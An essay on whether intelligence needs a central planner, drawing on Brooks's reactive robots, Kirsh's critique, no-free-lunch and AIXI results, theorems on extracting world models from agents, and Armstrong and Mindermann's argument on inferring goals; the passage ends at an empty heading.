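*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes Brooks's method for stacking reflexes. Brooks divided the robot's control system by behaviour, whereas other builders divided it into sensing, modelling, planning and motor control, and needed some of each before the robot could move. He listed eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact (level 0), wandering (level 1) and exploring (level 2), and ending with reasoning about how objects behave. The engineer builds a complete control system for level 0, debugs it and never alters it. The layer for level 1 reads signals from that system and sometimes overrides them, and each later layer does the same to those below. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

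Each layer consists of small finite state machines. Each machine is always in one of a few states, and it changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The machines share no memory, and a layer has no central controller. One machine can inhibit another, which blocks its outgoing messages for a set time, or suppress it, which replaces its incoming messages with others that it treats as if they came from the usual source. If a higher layer stops sending messages, the lower one takes over again.

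Brooks's first robot of this type, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars. Its bottom layer treats every object the sonars detect as pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance:

**F** = −Σ **u**ᵢ/*r*ᵢ²,

where *r*ᵢ is the distance to object *i* and **u**ᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points towards it. With a wall 2 metres to the left and a person 1 metre to the right, the forces are ¼ and 1, so Allen moves left. A separate reflex halts it if something is directly ahead.

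The middle layer picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. A module called Avoid adds this heading to **F**, and the result suppresses the simpler command to run away. The top layer looks for a distant point that seems reachable, using sonar at the time, though Brooks meant it to use cameras. It sends Avoid a heading towards that point, which suppresses the wandering. It then tracks the robot's movements until the robot should be close to the point.

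Brooks ran the robot with one, two and three layers. He never changed the lower layers when he added another, so his results also show how the robot behaves when the upper ones are removed.

| Layers running | What Allen did |
|---|---|
| All three | Headed for the most distant point in the room and detoured around people |
| Bottom and middle | Set off in random directions without hitting things |
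| Bottom only | Found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached |

Two people could herd Allen through doorways when only its bottom layer was running. Removing each layer made the robot look less purposeful, which is the opposite of what the removal claim predicts.

A defender of the removal claim could object that this started from the wrong end, since the top layer may be the reasoner and the reflexes beneath it the biases. In the code, Avoid does nothing until it has both a force and a heading. If an engineer deletes the part that computes the force and adds nothing in its place, Avoid never issues a command, and Allen stands still with a destination selected. If the engineer supplies a constant force of zero instead, Allen should drive straight at its destination. It would then have a stored target and a running estimate of its distance, the nearest thing the machine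 has to a goal. But nothing in the top layer predicts what will happen on the way or compares the value of one destination with another's. When faulty sonar readings put the target behind a wall, Allen usually stopped where the attraction of the target and the repulsion of the wall roughly cancelled out. It stayed there until another module detected that it was idle and triggered a new search.

### Walking and stealing soda cans

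Genghis, a six-legged robot from the same laboratory, weighed a kilogram and had two motors per leg. Its final control network contained 57 state machines, many of them the same few machines repeated for each leg. Brooks (1989) says it demonstrates that walking can emerge from simple reflexes with little central control. When a leg lifts, a reflex swings it forward. Another machine adds up the positions of all six legs and, if the total is too far forward, moves every leg back a little. The legs on the ground therefore push the body ahead whenever a raised leg swings. One more machine sets the order in which the legs lift.

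In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks lists the layers in the order he added them. Genghis could first stand, then walk without sensing, then adjust to rough ground and lift its feet over obstacles. The last layers used infrared sensors to make it walk only when a person was present, and to follow that person. Without the infrared layers, it would walk all the time because it would have lost a condition for starting, though an observer might take this for greater determination. Brooks and his colleague Pattie Maes also had an early six-legged robot learn to coordinate its legs. A switch on its belly signalled failure when the body dropped, and after about twenty trials per leg, over a minute or two, the robot walked with a steady gait.

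Herbert's task looks much more like the pursuit of a goal. It wandered through offices, took empty soda cans from people's desks and brought them back to where it had started. Jonathan Connell programmed it to keep no information for longer than three seconds and to pass no messages between its behaviours, which coordinated through their effects on the world. A laser system steered the robot until a can was in front of the arm, and the arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would retract its arm as if it had found the can itself.

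The robot got home by similar means. It followed rules at doorways, such as turning left after passing through one southbound. It used one set of rules on the way out, when its fingers were open, and another on the way back, when they were closed. Brooks points out that it did not plan paths or build maps, although it seemed to.

Brooks reports tens of trials of finding cans, more than a hundred pickups and many hours of navigation, but only one run that combined everything. The main obstacle was hardware: a chip came loose at least every fifteen minutes on average. One complete run is enough for the sufficiency claim, but it is weak evidence of how often the rules succeed. Herbert would also fail the tests for goal-directed action, because if its owner stopped wanting cans, it would keep collecting them until someone changed the program.

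### Shakey and the case against a central planner

Shakey, built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, did have a planner, a program called STRIPS. The robot received its goals by teletype and kept a description of its rooms as statements in formal logic. STRIPS stored the conditions each action required and the statements it would make true or false. Given the goal "block 1 is in room 2", STRIPS searched for an action that would make this true, such as pushing the block through the doorway. It then searched for actions that would meet the conditions for pushing, such as getting next to the block, and continued until it reached conditions that already held. Shakey therefore chose actions by their predicted outcomes. During some experiments, a person secretly moved a block, and the robot might later detect the change if it affected its task.

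Shakey relied heavily on specially prepared surroundings. According to Brooks, the rooms were carefully lit and bare apart from large blocks and wedges, and dark baseboards marked where the plain walls met the floor. Each face of a block was a different colour so that the edges would stand out. Even so, Shakey was "excruciatingly" slow, and a review of Brooks's book *Cambrian Intelligence* also calls it painfully slow. Brooks wrote in 1991 that no mobile robot had yet matched everything Shakey did in a more general setting, such as an ordinary office.

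Brooks took Shakey's slowness as evidence against the method of building a model, planning in it and then acting. But by his own account, most of the computing time went into seeing and building the model, and relatively little into planning. The slowness is therefore better evidence about the computer vision of the time than about planners. Shakey also had something like reflexes, since the routines that carried out its plans worked in tight feedback loops with a bump bar and wheel counts.

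In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks also uses evolution to argue against central systems. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects 450 million years ago, whereas writing is less than 5,000 years old. He infers that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move, sense and survive. He adds that the world is "its own best model", always up to date and complete, so a robot can look again instead of remembering. He also holds that most daily activity is routine and involves little planning or problem-solving.

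The evolutionary argument is weak because the time evolution took to produce an ability depends on when that ability became useful, as well as on how hard it is to build. Brooks considers the alternative explanation that symbols were the key invention and everything sped up once they existed. He replies that robots based on symbols performed worse than his, so the argument depends on how the robots performed.

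One of them, Toto, complicates it. Maja Matarić programmed Toto to build a map of an office, with one small group of state machines for each landmark and links between neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button for a destination, a signal spread outwards from that landmark and added up distances as it went. In effect, the network found the length *D* of the shortest route from each landmark *n*:

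*D*(*n*) = min [ℓ(*n*, *m*) + *D*(*m*)],

where *m* ranges over the neighbours of *n*, ℓ is the length of the link between them, and *D* is zero at the destination. The signal reached the landmark where Toto was standing along with a direction to go next. A different button produced a different route without any change to the rules.

Toto has no planning module, but its spreading signal serves the same function as a search over possible routes. By the readings of "core" set out earlier, it has a version of the general method but no distinct component. This is compatible with Müller's (2007) conclusion, in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, that Brooks's work as a whole differs from traditional AI in rejecting central control, not in how much representation it contains.

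### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, grants that a startling amount of activity needs no reasoning, but disputes Brooks's view that almost all activity can do without concepts. For Kirsh, having a concept means being able to recognise what several things have in common and to consider whether something else has it too. Someone with the concept of red can understand that an apple could be red and that paint could be red too.

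He illustrates the reactive case with a jigsaw puzzle. The player looks for a telling corner, tries a piece and lets the board show whether it fits. One correct placement never spoils another, so there is no need to look ahead. Reactive control works, Kirsh argues, when a creature can perceive enough cues from where it is and its moves have no irreversibly bad consequences later. He lists five kinds of activity that often break these conditions:

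- dealing with other agents whose behaviour has to be predicted
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, including future dangers
- understanding a situation from outside one's own viewpoint, as when following a recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as rearranging a refrigerator to fit a new pot
- creative activity, including much of language

When making tea for guests, pouring and stirring can run on reflexes, but someone has to work out how many cups are needed and how to stack the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour.

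In one of Kirsh's examples, a robot that finds soda cans by a streak of red and a shiny circle can't use those cues to find a coffee cup, so its builder must add another layer for cups. In another, a household robot asked for a midnight snack has to weigh taste, diet and comfort against one another. A simple scheme in which the strongest need wins can choose between hunger and thirst, but Kirsh doubts that it would lead a robot to turn down a bad breakfast for the promise of a five-course lunch.

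The machines support parts of both positions. Toto travelled to places beyond the range of its sensors, which is on Kirsh's list, but it needed a stored map. That supports Kirsh on memory and Brooks on central control. Allen and Genghis dealt with people without predicting what they would do, although nobody was trying to outwit the robots. Brooks reports no trials of Herbert on cups, so the argument about grasping remained a prediction. It applies mainly to detectors that engineers write by hand, because a network trained on many objects does not need a separate detector for each.

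Kirsh often argues that it is "hard to see" how a creature could manage without concepts, which doesn't prove that it couldn't. Even if he is right about every task on the list, he has shown only that robots need representations they can combine and reuse. Those representations could be spread across many mechanisms, so his argument counts against a pure collection of reflexes but doesn't show that robots need a single reasoner.

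Brooks responded to complaints about what his robots couldn't do by writing that nobody objects that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, so it is unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess. This is a good reason to study robots with limited abilities, but it does little to support his claim that the same method will eventually cover everything. He acknowledged the tension and asked for time.

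### Planners above reflexes, and robots on the carpet

In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) recalls the "firestorm" of interest that Brooks set off in a field that had taken sensing, planning and execution for granted. Three-layer architectures keep a planner and put reactive control beneath it. The bottom layer consists of skills, such as following a wall, that connect sensors directly to motors. A sequencer in the middle switches sets of skills on and off to carry out a task. The planner at the top reasons about goals and resources without having to keep up with every sensor reading. Brooks objected that such hybrids only slightly extend the limits of the reasoning system.

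Without the planner, these robots' skills can still keep them out of trouble but receive no new plans. Removing the skills does leave a reasoner with a goal, consistent with the removal claim, but like Alexander's side module it can't move the robot, because its plans only switch on skills that no longer exist. To get a robot that acts on its goals, an engineer would have to remove only the bad habits and leave the other skills in place.

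Reactive control also reached household products. Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis as a student. In 2002 the company launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Early models had no map. They spiralled outwards, followed walls, and turned in a new direction after hitting something, while sensors underneath stopped them at stairs.

Floor cleaning suits this approach for the reason Kirsh gave about jigsaws. Cleaning one patch doesn't get in the way of cleaning the next, and the robot can always come back to a patch it missed. But the approach is slow. Let *T* be the time the robot needs to sweep an area equal to the whole floor. If its path is close to random, the share of the floor it has missed after time *t* is roughly e^(−*t*/*T*). It has therefore missed about 37 per cent of the floor after *T* and 5 per cent after 3*T*, whereas a robot that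 cleans in neat rows could finish in about *T*. The formula fits real rooms less well, since a robot may rarely find its way through a narrow gap between chairs.

Manufacturers later added maps. In 2010 Neato sold a vacuum that mapped rooms with a laser, and iRobot followed in 2015 with a camera-based system. With a map, a robot could clean in straight rows and, after recharging, resume where it had stopped. From 2018, owners could also send a Roomba to a named room, which it can't see from the dock. Another limit was that a robot could run over a dog's mess and spread it across the carpet, which is the sort of irreversible consequence Kirsh had in mind. In 2021 iRobot introduced a model with a camera trained to recognise the mess and avoid it.

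These machines show that a collection of simple rules is enough for avoiding people, walking over rough ground, fetching a can and, given enough time, cleaning a floor. The rules were few enough for engineers to write, and they worked in rooms whose exact layout nobody had programmed. None of these jobs is one in which an early choice can ruin a later one. In 1990 Brooks still considered getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work together productively an unsolved problem, and a year later he wrote that nobody could yet say whether the approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems. That leaves open whether larger collections of rules would fail in principle or had only become too difficult to design by hand.

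Learning offers a way round the design problem, but Brooks doubts one popular version of it. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticises companies that hope to teach humanoid robots to use their hands by training them on videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense. His objection is to the missing sensory data, not to the lack of a central reasoner, and even a robot with an excellent planner would have the same trouble without a sense of touch. He also expects that the successful "humanoids" of the next fifteen years will mostly have wheels.

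## What mathematics says about learning without bias

A robot that learns its rules from examples needs some basis for handling cases the examples don't cover. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no inductive bias, and so no preference among the rules that fit the examples, has no such basis and can only repeat the answers it has seen.

Suppose a robot has to learn which objects to pick up, and its sensors detect only whether each object is small, whether it is hard and whether it is shiny. That makes 2³ = 8 kinds of object. A rule assigns "pick up" or "leave" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A teacher gives the right answer for five of the eight kinds.

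| Small | Hard | Shiny | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | pick up |
| yes | yes | no | pick up |
| yes | no | yes | pick up |
| no | yes | yes | leave |
| no | no | no | leave |

Eight rules (2³) fit all the examples, because each of the three unseen kinds could still go either way. For an object that is small, soft and dull, four of these rules give "pick up" and four give "leave", and the split is the same for the other two unseen kinds. A learner that treats the eight rules alike therefore has no basis for choosing what to do with an object of an unseen kind. More examples would not help with the kinds that remain unseen. With ten sensors there are 1,024 kinds of object. After the robot has seen examples of 1,000 of them, about 17 million rules remain, and they still split evenly on each of the other 24.

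The robot can settle all three unseen cases if it prefers rules that depend on at most one sensor. Only eight of the 256 rules are this simple, and only one of those fits the five examples: pick up whatever is small. But the robot's answers may be wrong. If the teacher's rule was really "small, and also hard or shiny", which fits the five examples equally well, the robot will pick up the small, soft, dull object when it should leave it.

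David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, which became known as a no-free-lunch theorem. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen cases if the average gives equal weight to every possible problem. For yes/no problems, that accuracy is 50 per cent. In the example, whatever the robot answers about the three unseen objects, it gets 1.5 of them right on average across the eight remaining rules. On this average, a learner that looks for the simplest rule does no better than one that finds the simplest rule and then predicts the opposite.

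### One preference for many tasks

Some researchers have taken the theorem to mean that every problem needs its own specially designed learner, which would favour the view of intelligence as a bundle of special-purpose parts. Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all the worlds the theorem averages over have no pattern. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that prints the data. The chance that a random string of bits can be printed by a program at least 20 bits shorter is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 500,000, but real datasets can be compressed by far more than 20 bits.

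In a world with patterns, a preference for short rules pays off on many kinds of problem. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard bound to show why. With probability at least 1 − α,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2*m*],

where *K* is the length in bits of the rule's shortest description and *m* is the number of examples. Take 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence. A rule that fits in 100 bits can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. For a rule that needs 10,000 bits the margin is 59 points, which guarantees nothing useful.

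They also tested how widely one such preference applies. They rearranged tables of data about airline delays and online clicks into pictures and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The data had no spatial structure, yet the networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Untrained language models, whose weights were random, already favoured simple continuations of number sequences.

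This shows that the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that learners must be specialised. It is weaker evidence for a core of intelligence, because the training procedure is what is general. The same broad learner might produce a robot with one planner or ten thousand narrow rules, depending on which fits the training data more simply.

A specialist could also still be the better use of the same effort. The forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that a general agent only has to do well in most environments, but asks how much effort generality takes. Suppose an AI's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities, and that the same effort can produce scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) or (100, 5, 5). The products are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided design is the most powerful. The numbers are invented, and the post gives no evidence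 that real trade-offs look like this. One commenter suggests that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module may be a "skill acquisition module", which would build specialised modules without being generally intelligent. This suggestion fits the results of Goldblum and colleagues fairly well.

### AIXI and its reference machine

Marcus Hutter tried to define the best possible general reasoner by ignoring all limits on computing power. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets out the result, an agent named AIXI. It has a goal, which is to maximise reward, and no rules for particular tasks. At each step it acts and then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every environment ν that a program could generate and predicts with a weighted mixture of them all:

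ξ = Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) ν,

where *K*(ν) is again the length of the shortest program. An environment with a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ. No computer can run it, since the optimal action is not computable.

Program length depends on the language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs (the reference machine). The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction, because changing it changes every program length by at most a constant and so adds only a limited number of wrong predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no such limit on how much the choice can affect AIXI.

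Their main construction works for any computable policy. For example, suppose a robot runs AIXI and the policy is "stay in the dock". The reference machine can be chosen to assign a very short program to a world that is normal while the robot stays in the dock but gives zero reward forever once it leaves. While the robot stays, this world looks the same as the normal one, so nothing the robot sees can reduce the bad world's weight. The weights can be set so that the robot gives the bad world a probability of about 91 per cent. Leaving is then worth at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. If staying is worth more than 0.1, the robot stays, and its calculations are correct given its starting weights.

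Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid" shows that AIXI with a bad enough reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible on a fixed version of this measure. If the measure instead uses a bad enough machine, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

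Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived and call them unnatural, but they know of no accepted definition of a natural machine. One could require that programs have short translations into some standard language, but then someone has to choose that language. Another remedy is to force the agent to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a possible world at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that world were real. This would get the robot to leave its dock, but it might also lead it to try the stairs. Leike and Hutter warn that one exploring agent with good long-run guarantees has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

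AIXI is about as close as theory has come to a pure core of intelligence, and it too has an inductive bias. Its reference machine determines how much weight it gives each possible environment, and without those weights it couldn't compare the expected rewards of any two actions.

### When the more biased rule predicts better

Statistical bias can also be worth keeping. Suppose the true value at some point is *f*, an observation *y* equals *f* plus random noise with variance σ², and a learner's estimate *f̂* depends on which data it happened to see. The expected squared error of its prediction then splits into three parts:

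E[(*y* − *f̂*)²] = (*f* − E[*f̂*])² + E[(*f̂* − E[*f̂*])²] + σ².

The first term is the squared bias. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate would change with a different sample of data. The noise is beyond the learner's control.

A delivery robot might need to tell people how long its next trip will take. Trips average 58 seconds through corridor A and 62 through corridor B, with a variance of 100 in each. The robot has made four trips through each corridor. It can average each corridor's trips separately, which gives unbiased estimates, or pool all eight trips, which gives an estimate centred on 60 seconds and so biased by 2 seconds for each corridor.

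| Rule | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| One pooled average | 4 | 12.5 | 100 | 116.5 |

The biased rule predicts better for up to twelve trips per corridor. After 100 trips through each, the errors are 101 for the separate averages and 104.5 for the pooled one, so the robot should switch to separate averages. The harm a bias does also depends on how the robot uses the estimate. The pooled average would be useless for choosing a corridor, because it is the same for both.

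Gigerenzer and Brighton based their 2009 defence of heuristics on this formula. To illustrate it, they fitted curves to London's daily temperatures for a year. A polynomial of degree twelve followed the year's data more closely than one of degree three. But when they fitted curves to samples of only thirty days, simple curves predicted the other days better, because the complicated ones fitted random variation in the sample. They make the same argument for take-the-best, a heuristic that compares two options on the most reliable cue that separates them and ignores the rest. With few examples, it often predicts better than methods that weigh every cue. People who ignore information may therefore be responding sensibly to small samples.

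If they are right, deleting a robot's heuristics could make it worse at its job even if a capable reasoner took over, and a reasoner with data from only four trips should itself choose the pooled average. But the heuristics' advantage shrinks as data accumulate, and a robot can record many trips. Something also has to pick a heuristic that suits the situation. Evolution or an engineer may have done that in advance, but a robot that picks by predicting each heuristic's results is already choosing by outcomes.

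### Extracting a world model from choices

The best formal case for a core is a proof about agents that can pursue many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tested Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. They proved that an agent that does well enough on a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, even if no one built a model into it.

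Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state completely.
- The probability *P* that an action in one state leads to another state never changes.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions.
- The agent takes goals as inputs. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.
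- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

An outsider who knows only how the agent responds to goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with *P* = 0.8, an agent that reaches 90 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 sub-goals gives an estimate within 0.06 of *P*. Longer goals reduce the error for any δ below 1. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it maintains its small share of successes over long enough tasks. Rare events are an exception. With the same agent and *P* = 0.001, the permitted error is nearly five times the probability, so the robot need not have learned that a shelf collapses one time in a thousand.

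The extraction works by offering the robot bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. An experimenter gives the robot an either-or goal that covers ten pushes: turn left first and have the door open at most *r* times, or turn right first and have it open more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, turning right is the better bet, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When *r* is 7, turning left is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore changes its first turn between *r* = 6 and *r* = 7, which tells the experimenter that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The first turn commits the robot to one bet, so the experimenter can learn this without anyone pushing the door. An imperfect agent may change its turn slightly too early or too late, which widens the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives the whole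 model.

Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely at every goal length, which breaks the last condition. The average error of the extracted model still fell at about the rate in the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimise only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind, because the same choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. The theorem doesn't apply to the can-collecting robot Herbert either, since nobody could give it a goal. Most of the reflex robots are therefore consistent with the theorem. Toto is also consistent with it, because it accepted different destinations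 but had a map.

Richens and colleagues also state explicitly that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. The betting procedure would extract the same model from a gigantic table that lists the right first move for every goal, although no part of the table predicts anything. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that requiring a world model for reasoning confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without having the kind of core that the removal claim needs.

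Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, so a robot can't avoid learning about its environment by acting randomly. The model extracted from an agent that randomises is less accurate than the model extracted from one that doesn't. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for partly hidden worlds that an experimenter can reset to an earlier state.

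*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and derives from this that the agent needs memory. Suppose two rooms look the same from the doorway, and a robot must remember its route to tell which one has the charger. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two routes, it must give the same answer in both rooms and will be wrong in one. A robot that forgets everything after three seconds, as Herbert did, can't do well on a set of tasks with many such cases.

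Nayebi also considers tests that come in separate groups, such as navigation and grasping, and proves that the memory must keep the distinctions each group requires, which he calls informational modularity. This constrains what the memory contains, and one shared store could satisfy it as well as several separate ones, so the result doesn't show whether the agent has a single faculty or a bundle of parts. What an agent has to model depends on its tasks, and no theorem of this type can show that it must make a distinction its goals never test.

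*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct criticism. It considers agents whose next action depends only on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any δ below 1 there is some long goal on which its success rate falls below the required share of the best possible rate. The agent therefore can't meet the original condition at every goal length, so the guarantee that its model is accurate everywhere no longer applies. A robot's model may, for example, be exact about the front door but quite wrong about the cellar.

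Lu and colleagues replace the global guarantee with one for each transition. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a single transition, and δ is below one half, the error for that transition is at most

1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*P*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2δ).

For *P* = 0.8, δ = 0.05 and *n* = 20, this gives 0.035, whereas the bound from Richens and colleagues gives 0.13. But the procedure needs the true probability as an input, so an engineer must measure a door before using the procedure to check what a robot knows about it.

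Their result narrows the theorem without overturning it, and an experiment with a simulated robot offers some support for the theorem. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports extracting a world model from an agent that controlled a two-jointed reaching arm. The agent had learned by trial and error, without an explicit model, to move its fingertip to four target positions. A second policy, trained entirely on the extracted model, was close to optimal on three tasks. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better tended to have more accurate models. Controlling a simulated arm is much simpler than working in a real kitchen, but the agent had only four goals, far fewer than the theorem assumes.

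### How fast a lookup table grows

Nothing in these theorems rules out a robot that stores every answer, like Block's imagined conversation machine. Its size does. Suppose a robot can receive *b* different observations at each step and its task lasts *T* steps. If the right action may depend on everything it has observed so far, the table needs one entry for every possible history:

*N* = *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*T* = (*b*^(*T*+1) − *b*) / (*b* − 1).

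| Steps in the task | Entries if *b* = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 111,110 |
| 10 | about 11 billion |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 80 | about 1.1 × 10⁸⁰, more than the atoms in the observable universe |

Ten observations is a very small number for a robot. A camera with ten by ten black-or-white pixels can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different images, and a table covering only three successive images would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. Leike and Hutter point out that a program could come close to AIXI's intelligence score by storing AIXI's first *k* moves in a table, because later rewards count for little. This is true, but such a table quickly becomes impossibly large as *k* grows. The forum post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes the same practical point about trained networks, which have too little memory to store a response for every situation.

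The number of goals multiplies the number of entries again. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length. The 20-state world that Richens and colleagues used has 20 goals of the form "eventually reach this state". A goal may offer a choice among any set of these, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, one-stage goals of this kind. With two stages there are 400 ordered pairs of states, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, goals. The transition probabilities for the same world fit in a table of 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 numbers. A program that searches over those numbers can work out an answer to any of the 10¹²⁰ goals on request.

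That comparison explains why a robot with many goals might need the general method, but it rules out only unstructured tables. The gaze heuristic is a one-line rule that covers an unlimited number of trajectories. For one fixed job, a rule like this may be shorter than any model of the world. As the number of goals grows, a model with a search procedure becomes the shorter option, unless the goals have enough in common for a modest set of rules to cover them. Whether they do depends on the tasks and the building, and has to be determined by experiment because the theorems don't settle it.

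## Trying to recover a goal by subtracting biases

Even an observer who knew what a robot would do in every possible situation could not work out what it wants just by discounting its mistakes, because calling an action a mistake already presupposes an aim.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) made this problem precise by splitting behaviour into two parts. A reward function *R* represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner *p* turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the agent's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π completely and has to find the right pair.

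Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about people, but their argument applies equally to a robot like Alexander's, which fires when it sees blue and otherwise moves on. The table gives three compatible pairs, with the reward for each action.

| Planner | Fire at blue | Move on from blue | Fire at another colour | Move on from another colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
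| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent: fires at blue and otherwise moves on, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the perfect planner, the robot wants to fire at blue and never makes a mistake. With the perverse planner, it wants to avoid firing at blue but gets every decision wrong. With the indifferent planner, it has no goal. All three pairs predict that the robot will shoot at the hologram and, when it wears the inverting lens, burn yellow objects, so these tests can't distinguish them.

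Most people would say that the robot wants less blue in the world but doesn't understand holograms, which is another compatible pair. The opposite description, that the robot wants more blue and consistently picks the wrong way to get it, is also compatible. Every reward function, even one for growing tulips, is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

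This matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. Suppose an assistant has to paint a wall blue or grey, and either result may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the robot. The wrong colour can then be worse than the right one by as much as 2. Tossing a coin keeps the expected loss to at most 1, whatever the robot wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one, so the assistant can't improve on the coin.

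### Why the simplest pair is not the right one

When too many explanations fit, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the shortest program. The no-free-lunch theorem matters much less once a learner may prefer short rules, so one might expect that preference to help here too.

Some invented numbers show why choosing the simplest pair fails. Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy takes 1,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so if that step takes 20 bits of code, no compatible pair can be shorter than 980 bits. Adding "ignore the reward" and a reward of zero to the policy gives the indifferent pair, and adding "reward whatever the policy does" gives the perfect pair. If each addition takes 30 bits, both pairs fit in 1,030 bits, which is close to the minimum.

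A sensible pair must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Suppose this brings its length to 1,100 bits. If each extra bit halves a pair's weight, as in AIXI's mixture of possible worlds, the observer will give the indifferent pair about 10²¹ times as much weight as the sensible one. The observer also can't use simplicity to separate the sensible pair from its mirror image, since reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs.

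Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, and support this with evidence about how people judge irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would need to include the sizes of many such effects. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one individual who hears a new argument, so a description of someone's errors also contains information about whoever wrote it.

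The conjecture is easy to accept for Alexander's robot, because "wants less blue but is fooled by holograms, lenses and projectors" is hardly shorter than four lines of code. It is less obvious for a chess program, whose goal and search method can both be stated briefly. But if a sensible pair of goal and method is only as short as the indifferent one, comparing their lengths doesn't identify the goal.

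Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. If running time counts as well as length, the indifferent pair is still close to the minimum. Measuring only the reward's simplicity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, while measuring only the planner's favours the perfect and perverse pairs. As with AIXI, the choice of programming language matters. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0, but they would already have to know which pair that was.

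### What the observer has to assume

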